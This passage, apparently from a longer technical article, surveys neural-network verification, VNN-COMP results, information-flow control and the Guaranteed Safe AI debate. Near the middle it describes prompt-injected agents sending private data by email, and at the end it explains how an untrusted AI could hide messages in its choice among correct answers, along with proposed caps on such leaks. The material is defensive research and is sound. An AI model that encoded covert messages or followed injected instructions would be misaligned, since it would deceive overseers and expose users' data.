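In deeper networks, the difference between the two methods can be very large. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split CROWN's calculation between two graphics processors, which forced them to use plain intervals in parts of the network. For a small network with no relu inside those parts, the final bounds were the same to within rounding. For the deepest network they tested, the bounds changed by up to 792.

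When a verifier branches, each ReLU whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases. With 300 such units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, although good bounds usually let the verifier settle many of them together.

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a relu network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The value of that clause is then

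1 − relu(z − x − y)

since the relu equals 1 only when z is true and the other two are false. A network can add up these values to count the satisfied clauses, with extra units to rule out fractional inputs. Proving that the count never reaches the total means proving that the clauses have no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

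### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, thirteen tools took part this year. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups, and each tool could score up to 100 points per group:

| Tool | Score | Properties proven | Counterexamples found |
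|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 |

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a main track with only 16 groups of problems. The winner settled 94% of the problems. This is weak evidence of how well verification works in general, because the participants propose the problems and vote on which to include, and the set changes from year to year.

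The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, which appeared in 18 problems. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because some networks with more than 60 million parameters had only two to five inputs, so a verifier could split the input range finely. A proof can also cover a very small set of inputs, such as camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre in one group of problems.

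Verification can run out of time on harder cases. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that had been trained to make verification easier. One of them labelled 85% of test images correctly. For 60% of the images, the verifier could certify that the label was correct and would stay the same under any change of up to two brightness levels per pixel. Another 14% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

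Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and Agate gave 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. A false proof is harder to spot than a false counterexample, because the organisers can detect it only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. SobolBox reported that 204 properties held, although its author states that these reports are not proofs. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

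Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the order of operations can affect the rounding. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the boundary can become valid or invalid depending on these details.

Current language models are much larger than these networks, and their inputs are harder to describe. The competition's text problems concern classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that take a language model's encoding of a sentence as input, so the proofs do not cover the language model itself.

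*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why a verifier that can only query a model has to try every input in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. The paper concludes that a practical proof must cover a set of inputs that can be described compactly, such as all prompts that fit a pattern. Verifiers that read the weights can cover many inputs at once, but they need enough memory and bounds that stay tight through many layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds, which helps but still leaves a gap of several orders of magnitude.

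### Two loan scores that separate the guarantees

Even if the bank could verify its scoring model completely, it would still have to choose which property to prove, and proving the obvious one can leave the problem undetected.

Suppose the two groups are equally large and each lives in its own postcode, so the postcode always matches S. One possible score copies the postcode. It doesn't use the field for S, so a verifier can easily prove that flipping S in any file, with everything else fixed, changes nothing. But a bank using this score approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

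Suppose the file also records a fair coin flip K that has nothing to do with the applicant, and another score is S XOR K. This score works like the birthday encoder, with the coin flip in place of the birthday.

| Score | Effect of flipping S alone | Information about S | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the postcode | None, in any file | 1 bit | 100 points |
| S XOR K | Reverses every decision | 0 bits | 0 points |

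Each score passes one test perfectly and fails the other as badly as possible, because the flipping test holds the rest of the file fixed, while I(S;Ŷ) is calculated with the rest varying as it does in the population. Conditioning on another variable can lower or raise mutual information. Conditioning on the postcode lowers the postcode score's information about S from 1 bit to 0, while conditioning on K alone raises the coin score's information about S from 0 bits to 1.

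In the postcode example, "every input" includes applicants who don't exist in this population, because the proof compares a real applicant with a hypothetical one of the opposite sex in the same postcode. An information cap depends only on files that do occur.

The bank can strengthen the specification by requiring that the decision stay the same when S and the postcode change together, and the postcode score then fails. But the bank has to know that postcode is a proxy, and other features may act as proxies only in combination. A cap on I(S;Ŷ) covers all proxies without the bank having to identify them, but to check it the bank needs data from the right population with S recorded.

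Specifications like these compare two runs of the same network. The competition's older file format could not express such comparisons, but Ladner and colleagues report that a new version released this year can.

### Noninterference and measured leaks

Computer security researchers have long used a version of the flipping test. A program satisfies noninterference if changing only its secret inputs never changes anything an observer can see. The proof about the postcode score shows noninterference with S as the secret input.

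The *Quantitative security* slides treat noninterference as the special case of zero leakage. They reproduce a result that a deterministic program leaks zero bits exactly when it satisfies noninterference. This holds if the secret is the program's only input and every value of the secret is possible. If the program has other inputs, the leak has to be measured given those inputs. Otherwise, a program that outputs S XOR K, where S is the secret and K is an independent, uniformly random input, would count as leaking nothing.

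Noninterference is often too strict. A login program has to reveal whether a password is right, so its output depends on the secret. The field of quantitative information flow instead measures how much a program leaks. If there are a million equally likely passwords, one login attempt leaks about 0.00002 bits of mutual information and raises an attacker's chance of guessing the password afterwards from one in a million to two in a million. The slides propose that any such measure should be zero when noninterference holds, and that larger values should mean a greater threat. Mutual information meets only the first condition, as Smith's pair of programs showed.

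A proof about a program can also show a limit on how much information the program leaks. If a verifier proves that a deterministic program has at most 32 possible outputs, we know without sampling that it leaks at most 5 bits about its secrets, whatever their distribution.

In 2025, Costa and colleagues at Microsoft described Fides, and Debenedetti and colleagues described CaMeL. Both systems apply information-flow control to language-model agents, which read documents and use tools such as email. An ordinary program around the model tracks where each piece of data came from, and neither system tries to prove anything about the model itself. For example, the program might label a medical record as private and give the same label to any text the model writes after reading it. If the model then tries to email that text to a stranger, the program blocks the message, however cleverly an attacker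 has worded the instruction.

The size of the model doesn't matter, because the program assumes that everything the model has read could affect everything it writes. This assumption also makes the method strict, so an agent that has read one private record may no longer be able to send a harmless message about the weather unless someone removes the label. The tracking must cover the agent's decisions as well as its text. If an agent sends a message only when a patient's test is positive, the recipient learns the result even if the message is blank.

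### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including any uncertainty about those effects. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. One of their examples is a DNA synthesis machine that would make a sequence only if given a proof that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit.

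Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has symbols that match the relevant parts of the world closely enough. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the logic of its landing computer, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a transistor would not fail. He cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software. Companies also use formal methods on parts of self-driving cars, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

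Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new virus is harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

Steve Omohundro, who had proposed "provably safe" systems with Max Tegmark in an earlier paper, replied that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be easy to verify. He also argued that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events, and that engineers have formal models and design rules based on those laws. A proof only needs to bound what a system can do, so it doesn't have to simulate every atom. He expected AI systems to make proofs much easier to produce.

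The competition offers some support for that last point. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe had an AI coding system write Vibecheck in two months, and it came second, close behind a verifier based on years of research. But even if proofs take less work, people still have to decide what to prove. Another participant in the debate gave the example of a program that must not trigger an unknown bug in some database server on the internet. A proof would need a description of that server and of every other system the program might reach.

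The participants also disagreed about whether to analyse the AI system itself. Omohundro suggested using intervals to handle rounding errors, but a critic replied that on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the intervals would grow too wide to be informative. Omohundro answered that they didn't need to verify the model. It could write a simple control program and a proof that the program is safe, and a small trusted checker would reject any program without a valid proof. The critic doubted that such programs could compete with systems that don't require proofs.

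This last proposal seems most promising for tasks that people can describe exactly, such as keeping two motors from running in opposite directions. It is much weaker against harms that depend on human bodies or beliefs. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't solve that problem, because someone still has to calculate the bound and define "harm". Definitions are difficult even for a mechanical lock. When the two sides discussed a bet on whether anyone would produce a lock proven unpickable, one participant remarked that much of the work would lie in defining "pick".

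Information caps have the same problem. The engineers who put a lead wall around a radio leak also needed a complete list of the ways a signal could get out.

### Proofs about probabilities

Some methods prove bounds on a probability, which is a middle ground between proving a property for every input and estimating from samples. If the inputs to the earlier small network, whose score is the distance between x₁ and x₂, are independent and uniform, we can bound the probability that the score exceeds ½ by dividing the unit square into 16 equal cells and calculating the score's range in each. The score is always at least ½ in two cells, always at most ½ in ten, and could be either in the other four. The probability is therefore between 2/16 and 6/16. With 64 cells, the bounds tighten to 12/64 and 20/64, or 19% and 31%. The true value is 25%.

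Kofnov and colleagues (2025) derive upper and lower bounds on the whole distribution of a network's output when its inputs are random. This guarantee is an average one because it depends on the distribution of inputs, but it involves no sampling error. The bank could use such bounds to bound the postcode score's approval gap if it knew the distribution of files in each group.

For language models, the randomness can come from the model's own choice of words. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, bound the probability that a model's response to one prompt passes a given check. The check can be any deterministic program that reads the whole response, for instance one that searches for private email addresses. The method builds a tree of possible responses:

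1. Pick the unresolved sequence with the highest probability.
2. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add those branches to the tree.
3. If it is a complete response, run the check and record the result.

Suppose that when the search stops, the responses known to pass have a total probability of 60%, those known to fail have 5%, and the rest are unresolved. The probability of passing is then between 60% and 95%. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that limits calculated this way hold no matter when the search stops, and that no other search order resolves all sequences above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

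Proving a prompt risky is much easier than proving it safe. If the firm requires a 99% pass rate, the 5% of known failures is enough to reject the prompt. To accept a prompt, the method has to find passing responses whose probabilities add up to 99%. Long responses can make this impossible. If the most likely next token always has a probability of 90%, the most likely 200-token response has a probability of about 7 · 10⁻¹⁰, and the method would have to check at least 1.4 billion such responses to reach 99%.

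Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on privacy, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, their method certified risk in up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling-based method did. They also drew adversarial system prompts at random and showed, with 95% confidence, that for every model and task, at least 42% of such prompts were risky. The bound for each prompt is proven, while the claim about the whole distribution of prompts is a high-probability guarantee.

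Gross and colleagues (2024) prove lower bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers that find the largest of a few numbers. One proof consists of running the model on every input. Shorter proofs draw on an understanding of how the model works to cover many inputs with one argument, but they tend to give weaker bounds. Small errors in the weights with no evident pattern are a major obstacle, because these proofs must allow for the worst way the errors could add up.

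### Estimates without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives up proof in order to deal with failures too rare to appear in any sample. According to a researcher's personal account of the programme, ARC aims to estimate from a model's weights how often the model would fail catastrophically on a given distribution of inputs, and then train it to lower that estimate. The estimate must be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes unseen behaviour resembles behaviour seen so far.

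The account illustrates this with the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If we check 1,000 numbers and 520 of them do, sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimate might start from the assumption that each number is equally likely to have an even or odd number of prime factors, independently of the others. The 1,000 checks then give us the answer for only those 1,000 numbers, so the overall estimate becomes 50.000002%. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong too, and ARC hopes that someone can then find the missing structure and add it to the calculation.

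One of the programme's best results so far is a method that estimates the average output of a simple network more efficiently than sampling, but its accuracy is an average over networks with random weights, and training makes weights far from random. The group proposes to record structure as training creates it, but says it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. It has also spent little time on realistic inputs or on how to define good behaviour. For now, the programme cannot guarantee anything about a deployed model.

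### Combining a proof with a cap

A proof can establish the assumption that an information cap most depends on. Suppose the bank proves that its scoring program reads only Z and a random number generated independently of the applicant. This rules out a side path inside the program. With groups of equal size, a cap of 0.0072 bits on I(S;Z) then limits the approval gap to 10 percentage points for applicants from the population in which the cap holds. The bank needs both results, because the cap covers only Z, not anything else the program might read, and the proof doesn't establish what Z contains.

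Dalrymple (davidad) has proposed the reverse combination, which caps the information in outputs already proven correct, because an untrusted AI system could hide a message in its choice among correct answers. Suppose it plans a delivery route with ten stops, and any order meets the specification. There are about 3.6 million orders, so the choice can carry 21.8 bits to an accomplice who knows the code.

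If the specification allows only one answer, the AI system can't convey a message through its choice of answer. If the answers differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the order of a list, a trusted program can sort them into a standard form. Otherwise, Dalrymple suggests proving a limit on the number of correct answers that behave differently, and he mentions 2 bits per day as a possible allowance. If there are too many correct answers, trusted randomness could help choose among them, and a bound on the KL divergence from a neutral choice would limit how much information the AI system can convey.

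The cap would hold even if nobody could detect the message. But enforcing a very small cap may take too much computation. One participant expected that the method could rule out a leak of a gigabyte, but perhaps not one of a few hundred bits. Even a cap of 2 bits per day would let a 128-bit key leak in 64 days, unless the key changed more often.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the claim covers | Main assumptions | Access needed | Scale | Typical failure |
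|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information cap | Every later stage that sees only Z, on average over a population | No side path, same population | Control of the encoder, or enough samples | Later stages of any size | Rare severe cases, or a cap too loose to be useful |
| Network verification | Every input in a stated set | Right specification, correct verifier, matching arithmetic | Weights | Up to 138 million parameters in VNN-COMP 2026 | No answer in time, or a proxy that the specification omits |
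| Noninterference and label tracking | Every change to the secret, with other inputs fixed | Complete list of outputs, correct labels | Program code, or control of all data passing through | Models of any size, if the tracking is outside the model | Blocked harmless outputs, or a proxy among the other inputs |
| Proven bounds on a response's probability | All responses to one prompt | Right check, same sampling settings | Next-token probabilities | Models with 4 to 70 billion parameters | Long answers that stay unresolved |
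| Mechanistic estimate | Average over a distribution of inputs | Unproven assumptions about independence | Weights and a record of training | Simple networks with random weights | Hidden structure that makes the estimate wrong |
| Proof plus a cap on choices | Every accepted output and any message hidden in it | Right specification, trusted checker and randomness | Control of everything that leaves the system | Proposal only | Too many correct answers, or a slow leak over many outputs |
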